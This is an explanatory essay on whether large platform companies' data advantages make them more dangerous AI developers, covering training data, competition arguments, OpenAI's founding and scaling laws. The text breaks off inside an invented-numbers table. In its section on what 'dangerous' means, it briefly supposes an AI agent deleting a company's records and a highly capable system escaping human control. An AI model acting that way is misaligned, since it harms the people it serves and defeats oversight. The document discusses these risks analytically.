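# Do the data advantages of large platform companies make them more dangerous AI developers?

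## What data platform companies hold and how it enters AI models

A platform company's main business is a service used by a very large number of people, such as a search engine, social network, phone system or online shop, and it collects data from that use. The best-known American examples are Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and X, and China has Tencent, ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu. All of them have moved into artificial intelligence. Because AI models learn from data, economists, regulators and safety researchers have asked whether companies with so much of it can build powerful systems faster than other developers and with fewer obstacles.

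A data advantage here means data useful for AI that one developer has and its rivals cannot get at a similar cost. Wikipedia doesn't qualify, since anyone can download it. Google's record of which search results people click on is a data advantage, provided the record is useful for AI.

### The kinds of data

Most of the text used to train language models comes from public web pages. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set remedies in the US government's monopoly case against Google Search, gives one of the fullest public accounts of how a platform company uses these pages. Google trains its Gemini models on pages it has copied from the web into a repository called Docjoins. An internal Google document in the court record compares Docjoins with Common Crawl, a free archive that any developer can use. Common Crawl's latest release at the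 time held a little over three billion documents and was described in the Google document as "much smaller" than Google's collection. Access to even public data can therefore be unequal, because a company that crawls the web to run a search engine has already paid for much of the collecting.

Licensed material is open to anyone with money. Reddit, a discussion site, made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI, according to Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*. (She directs a center at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, and she writes as a critic of the large platforms.)

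Anyone can view public posts and videos on a company's service, but the company may be the only one free to train on them. People upload more than 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Radsch writes that Google trains models on YouTube material and has told other companies that doing the same would break YouTube's terms of service. The Hamburg data protection authority's *Meta starts AI training with personal data* (2025) says that Meta's training also covers public material, including adults' posts, comments, photos, videos and captions from all past years.

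Meta says in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it does not train AI on the content of private messages with friends and family unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features. Meta added this exception in March 2026, and it lets one person in a group make the choice for the rest.

Platform companies also hold user-interaction data, which are logs of what people ask a service and how they respond to what it shows them. For a search, the logs can include the query, the link the user chose, how long they hovered over it, and whether they came straight back to the results. No crawler can collect this data from outside the service. Users' ratings of AI answers are also interaction data, whether users press a thumbs-up button or complain and rephrase their question. Developers can also pay people to rate answers, so a company without users can buy a substitute for at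 least some of this data.

Synthetic data is text, images or other material that an AI model produces for training another model or a later version of itself. Developers need a good model and computing power to produce it, but they don't need users.

### Who holds what

The best evidence on what companies train on comes from the European Union, whose AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The three most important summaries for platform data are Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro; Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers Muse Spark; and *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) from SpacexAI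 (formerly xAI). AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that grades the summaries from A+ to F, lists 80 of them, but also lists another 46 models for which its researchers expected a summary and found none.

| Company | Data from its own services | Training sources named, or state of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Searches and clicks, YouTube videos, email, maps, phone use, Gemini chats | Crawled web, private datasets from third parties, user data such as Gemini chats, synthetic data |
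| Meta | Facebook and Instagram posts, messages, viewing and advertising records, AI chats | Crawled web, licensed and other private datasets, Facebook and Instagram data, AI chats, synthetic data |
| Microsoft | Bing searches and clicks, LinkedIn posts, GitHub code, email, Copilot chats | Several summaries filed; Radsch reports training on LinkedIn, Bing and GitHub content |
| Amazon | Product searches, purchases, reviews, Alexa voice requests | Summary filed for Nova 2 Lite; AIAL grades its transparency C+ |
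| SpacexAI (X and Grok) | Posts, images and videos on X, direct messages, Grok chats | Crawled web, licensed and other private datasets, X posts and media, Grok chats, synthetic data |
| Tencent, ByteDance | WeChat messages and payments; Douyin and TikTok videos and viewing records | Summaries filed; AIAL grades Tencent's Hy3 C+ and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Pro C |
| Alibaba, Baidu | Purchases and product searches; web searches and clicks | No summary on AIAL's list |

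The middle column is much longer than the public record of what goes into training. The companies may not train on the rest, or they may train on it without disclosing it. The form asks whether a company trained on user data, but not how much it used or what difference the data made. Google's phrase "such as user chats with Gemini Apps" allows for other user data but doesn't name any. The form's size categories are also too broad to reveal much. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with three billion parameters (the internal numbers that a model adjusts as it learns) both fall into the top band for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens" (a token is a word or a piece of one). All of these figures come from the companies, and nobody has audited them.

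Meta says on its general page about training data that it trains mostly on unlabelled material from publicly available and licensed sources. It describes a narrower use for people's conversations with its AI, the "continuous improvement" of AI features. If that is right, Meta's private data about its users makes up a small part of its models' training data, but it can still matter a good deal, depending on the stage of training at which Meta uses it.

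### Following one click

Suppose someone types "boiler pressure too high" into Google, skips the first two results, opens the third and does not return to the results. Google now has a small piece of evidence that the third page answered the question. That evidence could affect an AI product in four places.

Data first enters a model during pre-training, the largest stage of training, when a developer trains an untrained model on enormous amounts of text. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. After trillions of steps the developer has a foundation model, a large model with broad knowledge that others can adapt to many uses. The developer also has to choose which text to train on. A witness in the Google case described one collection that filtering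 had cut to 0.14% of the source data.

Click data might help with that selection, because a page that thousands of people open and stay on is probably better than one they leave at once. But there is little sign that Google uses it this way. The court's account of filtering mentions duplicates, spam and inappropriate content but does not mention clicks, and the judge found that Google does not pre-train its base Gemini models on click data. That finding covers only the data the models are trained on, so popular pages might still be more likely to pass the filter, though no documents currently support this.

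A pre-trained model can continue a text but is not yet a helpful assistant, so developers train it further on smaller and more carefully chosen data, a stage called post-training. Google lists three kinds of post-training data for Gemini 3 Pro. Instruction-tuning data pairs requests with good responses. Reinforcement learning data lets the model attempt tasks and learn from a score. Human-preference data records which of several answers people liked better.

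The click on a boiler search result is somewhat like a preference, but a weak one, because the person chose between web pages and never saw an AI answer. Google uses what the court record calls "Search data" to post-train the version of Gemini that writes the summaries at the top of its results page, but nobody at trial defined the term precisely. Chats are much better suited to post-training, because when a user tells an assistant "no, I meant the other valve", the chat then contains a question, a bad answer and a correction.

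Click data has its clearest effect in grounding, which happens after training, when the model answers a user. A trained model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes produces plausible but false statements. Grounding reduces both problems by giving the model documents to work from. The software turns the user's question into a search query, sends it to a search engine and gives the model the text of the top results. The model writes an answer based on that text, often with links, so the quality of the pages limits the quality of the answer. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat search results as fact.

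The path from a user's click to Gemini's answer is documented. Google trains a ranking model, RankEmbed, partly on its search logs. A quick search tool, FastSearch, uses RankEmbed's signals to pick the pages that ground Gemini's answers. When someone searching for help with a boiler clicks a result, that click, along with those of millions of other people, therefore helps determine what Gemini reads when another person asks about boilers later. The click itself never enters the language model. If Google switched off the search tool, Gemini would lose this benefit but could still write code and reason through proofs as well as before.

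Personalisation is the last place where this data can enter. An assistant with access to someone's history could take the boiler search into account when the same person asks for a plumber, and give a different answer from the one a neighbour would get. This too can work without retraining, because the software can add facts about the user to the text that the model reads before it answers. Radsch counts personalisation among the uses of first-party data, but the EU summaries leave it out because they cover only training. Of the four uses, only personalisation depends on knowing which user did what, since the other three work just as well on the combined behaviour of many users.

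### Laboratories that became platforms

OpenAI is both an AI laboratory and a large consumer platform. It began in 2015 as a research organisation with no consumer service, and it released ChatGPT in November 2022 without a search engine or a social network to draw on. By the end of July 2026 it had more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The latest figure, from early December, is over 1.2 billion weekly users, more than 100 million of them paying, as reported in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, which cites Bloomberg. Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion users, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*.

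People increasingly use ChatGPT for questions they used to type into Google. Schwartz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*, quotes OpenAI's Adam Fry as saying that ChatGPT's "search-like" queries are roughly a fifth of Google's. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (Free Press Journal, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not explained how it made the comparison, so the figure is uncertain. Even a tenth would be a very large number of questions. OpenAI also trains on user data, and it has built its own search index after quality problems with outside providers. In Maynard's comparison of the EU filings, OpenAI reports using the same six categories of source as Meta and xAI, from public datasets to user data.

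Other firms have combined platform data and AI development by merging. X and the laboratory that makes Grok are now one business, and SpacexAI trained Grok 4.6 partly on anonymised records of how programmers work in Cursor, a coding tool.

"Platform company" therefore describes a position that a firm can reach, and OpenAI has reached it. OpenAI started without a billion people's chats, and a good model brought in the users. It may well benefit now from a data feedback loop, in which more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists such loops among the risks to competition, both for data and for foundation models. But when a strong developer has a large user base, data from those users may not be what made it strong, since the users may have come because its model was already good.

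### What "dangerous" can mean

People who call an AI developer dangerous may have quite different events in mind, and data bears on each of them differently.

Some people who call an AI developer dangerous are worried about accidents, in which a model does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted. For example, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, might delete a company's records while tidying up. The case that most worries safety researchers is a very capable system working to escape human control. The risk depends on how capable the model is, how well its developer understands and tests it, and how much it can do without a person's approval. Data about users matters to this risk mainly if it lets a company build stronger models sooner than it can make them safe.

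Others use "dangerous" to refer to misuse, in which the model follows the instructions of someone who uses it to cause harm. For example, a criminal might get help with fraud or breaking into computers, or a customer might make fake pictures of a classmate. The risk depends on who can use the model, what it refuses to do, and whether someone could steal a copy. A platform company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a week, including careless and malicious users. But it may also have years of experience catching spammers and fraudsters.

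The remaining worry is that a company or government could deliberately use AI to gain control over people, for example by watching them, influencing their beliefs, or replacing the officials and employees who might have stopped it by refusing to cooperate. Personal data contributes most directly to this risk, because a record of what someone fears, buys and reads is useful for manipulating them even if the AI model is mediocre.

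A step that lowers one of these risks can raise another. If a company keeps its best model private, criminals have less to misuse, but its executives have a capability that nobody else can match or inspect. Publishing the model for anyone to download gives outsiders the same capability and lets them inspect it, but also gives criminals more to misuse.

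## The main positions and the questions that divide them

People fall into roughly three camps on platform data and safety. Platform critics think the data makes a company a more dangerous AI developer. Competition optimists think data gives no lasting advantage, and that open competition will bring better, cheaper and safer products. Competition sceptics think a few secure companies may be safer than many companies racing each other, because they have time to test and a government can supervise them more easily.

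Most people who have written about platform data in detail are lawyers, economists and campaigners who study market power. They write a lot about start-ups and monopoly but very little about accidents, so readers who care about safety often have to work out for themselves how the arguments bear on it.

### The case against the platforms

The critics' case rests on four premises:

1. Data from a platform's users helps the company build capable AI sooner.
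2. The company needs no outside data seller, investor or distributor, so nobody in those roles can say no.
3. The company can release a new model to billions of people at once.
4. When a few companies supply everyone, one company's mistake becomes everyone's.

In *Dismantling AI Data Monopolies Before it's Too Late*, Courtney Radsch (2024) defends the claim about speed in detail. She argues that user data may give the large platforms a "potentially insurmountable advantage" because good public text is becoming scarcer. The early developers copied the web when most of it was open and written by people. Since then, many publishers and social networks have blocked AI companies' crawlers or put up paywalls, and AI-generated text makes up a growing share of what is left. A company with a fresh supply of text from its own users therefore gains an advantage over companies without one.

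In her 2026 paper Radsch adds that a company gains power from the size of its archive, from setting the terms on which others can use its data, and from collecting new data whenever people use its products. A rival that buys an equally good archive today will therefore fall behind again next year. She concedes that exclusive deals between AI developers and outside data owners are extremely rare, and that bought data is unlikely to be decisive while that remains true, so her case depends mostly on the data that platforms collect themselves.

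The case that a fast developer is also a dangerous one rests on the premise about outsiders. An ordinary start-up needs others to sell it data, invest in it, and let its product into an app store or an office software package, and any of them could ask for more testing or walk away. A platform company can do without most of these people. Radsch describes companies quietly rewriting their terms of service to let themselves train on what users post, usually with everyone included unless they opt out. Website owners can refuse in theory, but a publisher that blocks Google's AI from using its pages may lose its place in Google's search results. By October 2024 rights holders had filed more than 30 lawsuits against AI companies over scraping, but a rich company can keep training while the courts decide.

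The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, makes a similar argument about funding and distribution. Companies with large profits elsewhere can lose money on AI for years while they look for profitable uses, and independent laboratories depend on those same companies for computing power. In 2025 AI Now described Microsoft as entitled to a fifth of OpenAI's revenue and able, in effect, to block OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company. Nobody outside Microsoft had comparable power over Microsoft's own AI work. But a partner with a veto may use it to protect its investment without considering safety, so the lack of an outside veto harms the public only if someone would have used it well.

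AI Now puts more weight on computing and distribution than on data. It expects that if models become cheap and interchangeable, the winners will be the companies that control "the paths to market", such as search engines, office software and phones. Its argument would therefore hold even if user data turned out to hardly improve a model.

The premise about release also depends on distribution. Radsch reports that Google has 15 products with more than 500 million users each, and that by the end of 2025 more than 60% of Google searches included an AI summary by default. Google can put a new model in front of people who are only looking up a train time, while a start-up has to persuade people to try its model.

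Radsch and AI Now say less about shared mistakes. Radsch quotes AI Now's prediction that the companies with the best data will "embed themselves as core infrastructure". That could cause problems, because if hospitals, banks and schools all use the same model, they all have its faults at the same time. Writers on financial stability have developed this idea further. According to a passage reprinted by DebateUS, a website for student debaters, any single weakness does more damage when many institutions rely on a few software platforms, cloud providers or AI models. The passage is about hackers, but the reasoning also applies to a model that fails without being attacked.

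### The fear of Google that led to OpenAI

The worry that one rich company would build powerful AI without enough restraint predates ChatGPT and is a large part of why OpenAI exists. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court documents from Internal Tech Emails, includes a May 2015 email to Elon Musk from Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a nonprofit, so that the technology would belong to the world. A month later he wrote that AI for "individual empowerment", spread among many people, seemed the safest version of the future.

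Musk gave a more personal account in court in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that OpenAI exists because Google's co-founder Larry Page called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over future digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). Musk had concluded that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously.

The founders planned a check of their own. In November 2015, Altman proposed requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during the dispute. The rule would go into the bylaws, and the researchers' contracts would refer to it.

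In these exchanges, the founders worried about money, computing power and control, and hardly mentioned Google's user data. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman first planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted to announce $1 billion "to avoid sounding hopeless relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", according to an email quoted by Fortune (2024). In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, estimated that one of Google's AI teams had about 100,000 of the chips used to train AI models, while OpenAI had 600. A month earlier, he had explained why the number of chips had begun to matter. Having many chips used to let a company run many experiments at once but could not make a single large experiment much faster, so universities could keep up. They fell behind when engineers learned to spread one experiment over hundreds of chips.

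When OpenAI was recruiting, Altman told Fortune (2015) that its researchers would have access to data from Tesla, Musk's car company, and that he would try to add data from Y Combinator's start-ups. So the founders considered data useful and saw other companies as a source of it.

Brockman and Sutskever were most afraid that one person might end up in charge. In September 2017 they wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was to prevent a dictatorship based on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They shared Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind laboratory, could create such a dictatorship. But their letter was mainly about Musk himself, who wanted control of OpenAI. They told him it was a bad idea to build a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose.

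This history supports the platform critics' premise about missing vetoes much more than their premise about data. It also comes from a lawsuit in which both sides had reasons to choose their evidence carefully. A jury rejected Musk's claims in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The emails are better evidence than the testimony of what the founders believed, because the founders wrote them years before anyone sued.

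### The case for open competition

Alden Abbott and Satya Marar work at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, they count a cost as a barrier to entry only if it delays or hinders new companies in a way that leaves consumers worse off than some government remedy would. Expensive data alone does not meet that test. An airline has to buy aircraft before it can sell a ticket, and investors lend it the money if they expect a profit. Investors have treated AI companies similarly. By March 2024 they had put $5 billion into Anthropic and $553 million into Mistral AI, neither of which owned a platform.

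Abbott and Marar also think newcomers can find substitutes for platform data. Newcomers can scrape the web, license archives, buy from data brokers or generate synthetic data, and they may not need very much if they choose well. In Abbott and Marar's example, a face-recognition system for a large American city would work better after training on 100,000 varied faces than on a million faces of people of one sex or race.

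In a 2024 article, Radsch calculates that YouTube users produce as much data in under a year, measured in tokens, as all the public text online, which she puts at 300 billion tokens. That total is too low, since Abbott and Marar note that Meta trained a single model, Llama 3, on 15 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, the research institute whose estimate Radsch cites, puts the stock of public text at roughly 300 trillion. Radsch also understates YouTube's output. At 30 tokens a second, 500 hours of video a minute comes to 54 million tokens a minute, but she gives that number as an hourly total. With both errors corrected, YouTube would need more than ten years to match the public text online, though its data would still be an enormous private supply.

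The optimists' other main argument is that people join a social network such as Facebook because their friends use it, but don't choose a chatbot for that reason. Abbott and Marar accept that feedback from more users can improve a model. They expect this to matter less as developers build more specialised models, for which a small, suitable dataset is better than a large general one.

Radsch has answered an earlier version of their argument. She thinks dominance is more likely when a service learns both from all its users together and from each one separately. An assistant that has spent three years learning how someone works would be hard to give up, even for a rival with a better model. The disagreement is partly about which products people will want. Someone who has handed over their diary and email will find it harder to change supplier than someone who uses AI to check a proof, who can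 switch in a minute.

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group that generally opposes new rules for technology companies, reaches a similar conclusion. Its 2026 white paper, *Integrating AI Assistants and Agents*, emphasises how quickly the leading companies change places. ICLE argues that even an unsuccessful newcomer can put competitive pressure on a leader, because the leader knows that the next newcomer might succeed.

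ICLE also responds to the premise about release. Meta put its assistant into the search bar of WhatsApp, and Italy's competition authority noted that users could not remove it. Yet ICLE puts Meta AI's share of the market below 1% in January 2026. Showing a product to billions of people clearly doesn't guarantee that they will use it. But ICLE's figures for ChatGPT are shares of chatbot traffic, and if its Meta figures are measured the same way, they may miss people who use the assistant inside WhatsApp, who matter most to the critics' argument.

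The Mercatus and ICLE papers both rely on a 2024 article by Geoffrey Manne, who founded ICLE, and Dirk Auer, who also writes for it. The papers' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups would be. The critics have commitments too, since Radsch and AI Now both campaign for limits on the large companies.

Neither paper argues that competition produces safer AI. Abbott and Marar come closest when they warn that government intervention can itself do harm. They argue that the US Federal Trade Commission's challenge to the merger of two medical companies, Illumina and GRAIL, probably delayed a cancer test and may have led to deaths. They would let courts judge each business practice on its effects, and they oppose forcing platforms to share data.

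A supporter could argue that competition improves safety because customers can leave a company whose assistant leaks their files or gives dangerous medical advice, and a company that expects this will test more carefully. People can also turn to other suppliers if one fails. The threat of losing customers works best when the customer suffers the harm and can tell who caused it. It doesn't work when the customer is a fraudster, who would switch to whichever company has the weakest safeguards. It also doesn't work well for rare disasters, because customers can't compare companies on something that has never happened.

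### The case for a few secure companies

Testing takes time, and a company that expects a rival to launch next week has a reason to cut it short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a project with a large lead could put more effort into safety. OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning in its 2018 charter. It promised to stop competing and start helping if another project that took safety seriously came close to building AGI first.

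Brockman had written to Musk in January of that year that OpenAI was not willing to destroy the world in "a down-to-the-wire race". Luisa Rodriguez raises the same worry about security in a more recent introduction to an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. She writes that AI companies neglect security measures that might work because those measures would slow them down against competitors. Her criticism of how the companies behave now supports the sceptics' premise about racing, but it doesn't show that a company with no close rivals would do better.

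Competition sceptics can also point to OpenAI, whose founders wanted a safer alternative to Google. By July 2017 Sutskever's list of what OpenAI would need to build safe AGI began with having the best AI results every year and included "an overwhelming hardware advantage". Six months later Musk warned that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure relative to Google" and called for immediate and dramatic action. People who had set out to make AI development safer had become convinced that they needed to go faster. A race can speed up even when each laboratory in it sincerely believes that it would be the safest winner.

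Platform data could make a company a less dangerous developer by making its business more secure. If people stay with a service because it is personalised to them, and advertising covers the costs, the company can delay a model for three months and still have its users when the model launches. AI Now thinks this wealth lets a company take risks without much fear of losing, while a competition sceptic thinks it lets the company be patient. Both could be true, because a company with its own money is freer to ignore investors, whether they want it to move faster or be more cautious.

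The other part of the case is that fewer developers would be easier to supervise. A regulator with 40 technical experts could send ten to each of four companies, but only one to each of 40 companies. Fewer developers would also mean fewer copies of dangerous models to steal and fewer executives who could make a reckless choice.

There are good objections to these arguments. A company with time to spare may not spend it on testing. It may also not feel secure, and if ICLE is right that leaders change quickly, no company has a lead secure enough for the argument to hold. Large companies can be hard to discipline even when they are easy to inspect, and AI Now accuses them of bending the law and capturing politics. The argument for a secure leader also applies when the lead comes from better chips or researchers, so it gives the sceptics a reason to welcome platform data only if that data produces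 the lead.

### Splitting expected harm into factors

The three camps can look as if they disagree about everything. It helps to split the harm a company might cause into parts. For one kind of hazard over one year, expected harm is

$$H = p \times q \times N \times s$$

Here *p* is the chance that the company's AI reaches a hazardous capability, such as the ability to move money without a person's approval, and *q* is the chance that a serious fault then gets past the company's checks. A fault can be an error by the model or a safeguard that a criminal finds a way around. *N* is the number of people the fault reaches, and *s* is the average severity of the harm to each person.

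The numbers below are invented. They are for the same company with and without a data advantage, under the assumption that the advantage speeds up the company's research and gives it a lead that it uses for more testing.

| Factor (all numbers invented) | Without data advantage | With data advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching the capability (*p*) | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that a fault passes the checks (*q*) | 10% | 5% |
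| People reached (*N*) | 10 million | 10 million |
| Loss per person (*s*) | $50 | $50 |
| Expected harm (*H*) | $10 million | $7.5 million |

The data advantage makes this company more capable and, on balance, less dangerous, but that result depends on how much its checks improve. At a 30% chance of reaching the capability, expected harm falls only if the chance of a missed fault drops below about 6.7%. If the company doesn't use its lead to improve its checks and the chance of a missed fault stays at 10%, expected harm rises to $15 million.

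### Which factor each camp disputes

Platform critics and competition optimists disagree about *p*. Radsch would expect the rise from 20% to 30%, or a larger one, because she thinks user data is becoming more valuable as public text runs short. Abbott and Marar would expect little change, since a company without a platform can buy or make the data it needs. Competition sceptics don't have to take sides, because they can accept that data speeds a company up and still think the extra speed is worth having if it creates a lead.

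The three camps disagree about *q*. A critic would reject the 5% in the table because a company with its own data has fewer outsiders who might object to a launch. If that raised *q* to 20%, expected harm would be $30 million, three times the figure without the advantage. An optimist would expect *q* to fall when customers can leave, and a sceptic when rivals are far behind. These effects can't both be the main one in the same market, so *q* is the hardest factor to settle by reasoning alone.

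The critics also object that the table holds *N* constant. If the platform with the data advantage can reach 100 million people instead of 10 million, expected harm rises to $75 million. To bring that back to $10 million, the company would have to cut its chance of missing a fault to about one in 150. But the company has some control over its reach, so it could also release the model to a small group first and watch for trouble.

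The comparison changes if the question is about the whole market. Suppose that 100 million people will use AI assistants whoever makes them. If ten companies without a data advantage serve 10 million people each, their combined expected harm is $100 million. If one platform with the advantage serves all 100 million, the expected harm is $75 million, which is more than any one of the smaller companies would cause but less than all ten combined. Concentration by itself doesn't raise the expected number of people harmed, because each small company has its own chance of failing.

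To support their premise about shared mistakes, the critics therefore need to claim that a failure hurts each person more when it hits everyone at once. This is plausible, because a customer whose bank stops working can use another bank unless all the banks run on the same faulty model. If the lack of alternatives doubled the loss per person to $100, the single platform's expected harm would be $150 million, and the ten small companies would be safer. They would lose some of that advantage if they had all built their products on one supplier's model.

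If an AI system escapes human control, the number of customers may hardly matter, because a model with a thousand users could do as much damage as one with a billion. The risk then depends on how many developers could fail. In the example, each small company has a 2% chance of building a hazardous system and missing the fault (20% times 10%). If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten fails is about 18%, against 1.5% for the single platform. The sceptics' case is strongest here, provided that the leading company tests more carefully and its rivals stay behind.

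The formula fits less well when a company deliberately misuses its power. The hazard then starts as a decision by executives, and *q* becomes the chance that nobody inside or outside the company stops them. Having only a few secure companies looks much less reassuring here, because the fear that Brockman and Sutskever expressed to Musk was about a leader nobody could remove. The personal data that makes people easier to manipulate could also raise severity.

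## How much user data improves a model, and who leads without it

A company's data makes it more likely to build a hazardous AI system only if the extra data makes its models noticeably better. Researchers have nearly always found diminishing returns from adding data, across many kinds of task.

### Why each extra example helps less

The usual method is to train the same kind of model on larger and larger samples and plot its error against the sample size. This plot is a learning curve, and it tends to follow a power law:

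$$\text{error} = a \times n^{-b}$$

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* sets the height of the curve, and *b* sets how steeply the error falls. If *b* is 0.1, ten times the data cuts the error by about 21% (10^−0.1 ≈ 0.79). Halving the error takes about a thousand times the data at that exponent, but only ten times if *b* is 0.3. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness and colleagues at Baidu found exponents mostly between 0.07 and 0.35, with language modelling near the bottom and speech recognition near the top.

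A lead in data therefore matters less as everyone's data grows. Suppose *b* is 0.3 and a platform always has ten times as many examples as a start-up. At first the start-up's error rate is 20% and the platform's is 10%. Once both have a thousand times as much data, the rates are about 2.5% and 1.3%. The platform still makes half as many mistakes. That difference matters if the product approves payments, but someone using it to draft emails may not notice.

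A huge query log can keep improving a service's answers to unusual questions long after it has stopped improving answers to common ones. A search engine may have received the query "weather London" a hundred million times and a particular boiler fault code only twice. Another search for London's weather would add almost nothing, but another for the fault code could be very useful.

### What doubling the data was worth in 2022

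The best-known formula for language models comes from Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted this equation, known as the Chinchilla law after a model they built to test their conclusions:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

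*L* is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. *N* is now the number of parameters in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training text. *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict language perfectly. The other four constants describe how quickly the loss falls as the model and the text grow.

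Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the underlying data from a chart and found that the published constants fitted it badly. Their *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024) gives *E* = 1.8172, *A* = 482.01, *B* = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, so the corrected formula gives:

$$L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739$$

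Doubling the text shrinks the last term from 0.0752 to 0.0583 and lowers the total loss to about 1.957, an improvement of less than 1%. For a model of the same size already trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Llama 3 was, another doubling reduces the loss by only 0.007.

The formula can also be used to estimate roughly how much a platform's private data would improve a model. At 54 million tokens a minute, YouTube's uploads come to about 28 trillion tokens a year. Adding a full year of them to Llama 3's 15 trillion would lower the loss by about 0.010, even if a token of home video were as useful for training a language model as a token of good text. Training on the combined data would also take nearly three times the computing power.

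A fall in loss as small as these can accompany a large gain in ability, because most tokens in a text are easy to predict and an average over all of them hides improvement on the few that require understanding. The Chinchilla law describes only pre-training, and it was fitted to models much smaller than today's. It is good evidence that more text of the same kind has diminishing returns, but a poor guide to how capable a model will be in 2026.

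### Improvement without more user data

Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check. The developer gives the model a math or programming problem, lets it try many times, and strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, published an example in January 2025. Its R1-Zero model trained this way without first studying any human-written solutions, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. This training required problems, an answer checker and computing power, but no user data.

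Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. He attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same effect across the industry. Progress sped up on three of its four measures when reasoning models arrived, and these models improved two to three times as fast as others. Developers made several changes at about the same time, including giving models more computing power to think before answering, so nobody can attribute the entire gain to reinforcement learning. The three measures also rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Progress may have been slower on tasks such as giving tactful advice, which no program can score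 reliably.

Synthetic data has further reduced developers' dependence on users for training data. A developer can ask one model to write thousands of explanations, keep those that pass a test, and train the next model on them. However, *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports that when successive language models were trained on their predecessors' output, later models lost the rarer features of the original text. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that keeping the original human text in the mix avoided this collapse. Developers still need human text, but they can reuse what they already have.

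Pre-training itself has recently begun to improve much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pre-training loss of 13 of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). All were tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which was not in their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The later rate is about seven times as fast, whereas standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown.

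A sudden supply of user data is an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT's audience had been growing for years before the break in the trend. gw (2026) offers a simpler explanation in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, with plenty of unused computing power available. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same on this measure, which fits gw's account. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the graph's shape might be a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

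### Learning from everyone and learning about one person

A data feedback loop may not give a company much protection from rivals. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study when it does in *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023). In their model, firms compete for customers over many periods, and each firm's product improves as people use it. A firm can pool its customers' data to improve the product for everyone (across-user learning), and it can also use each customer's own history to improve the product for that customer (within-user learning).

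The following example assumes that both companies charge the same price and uses invented numbers for what an assistant is worth to a customer each month.

| Source of value (all numbers invented) | Incumbent | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Basic quality of the model | $10 | $13 |
| Learning from all users | $5 | $3 |
| **Total for a new customer** | **$15** | **$16** |
| Learning from this customer's past three years | $4 | $0 |
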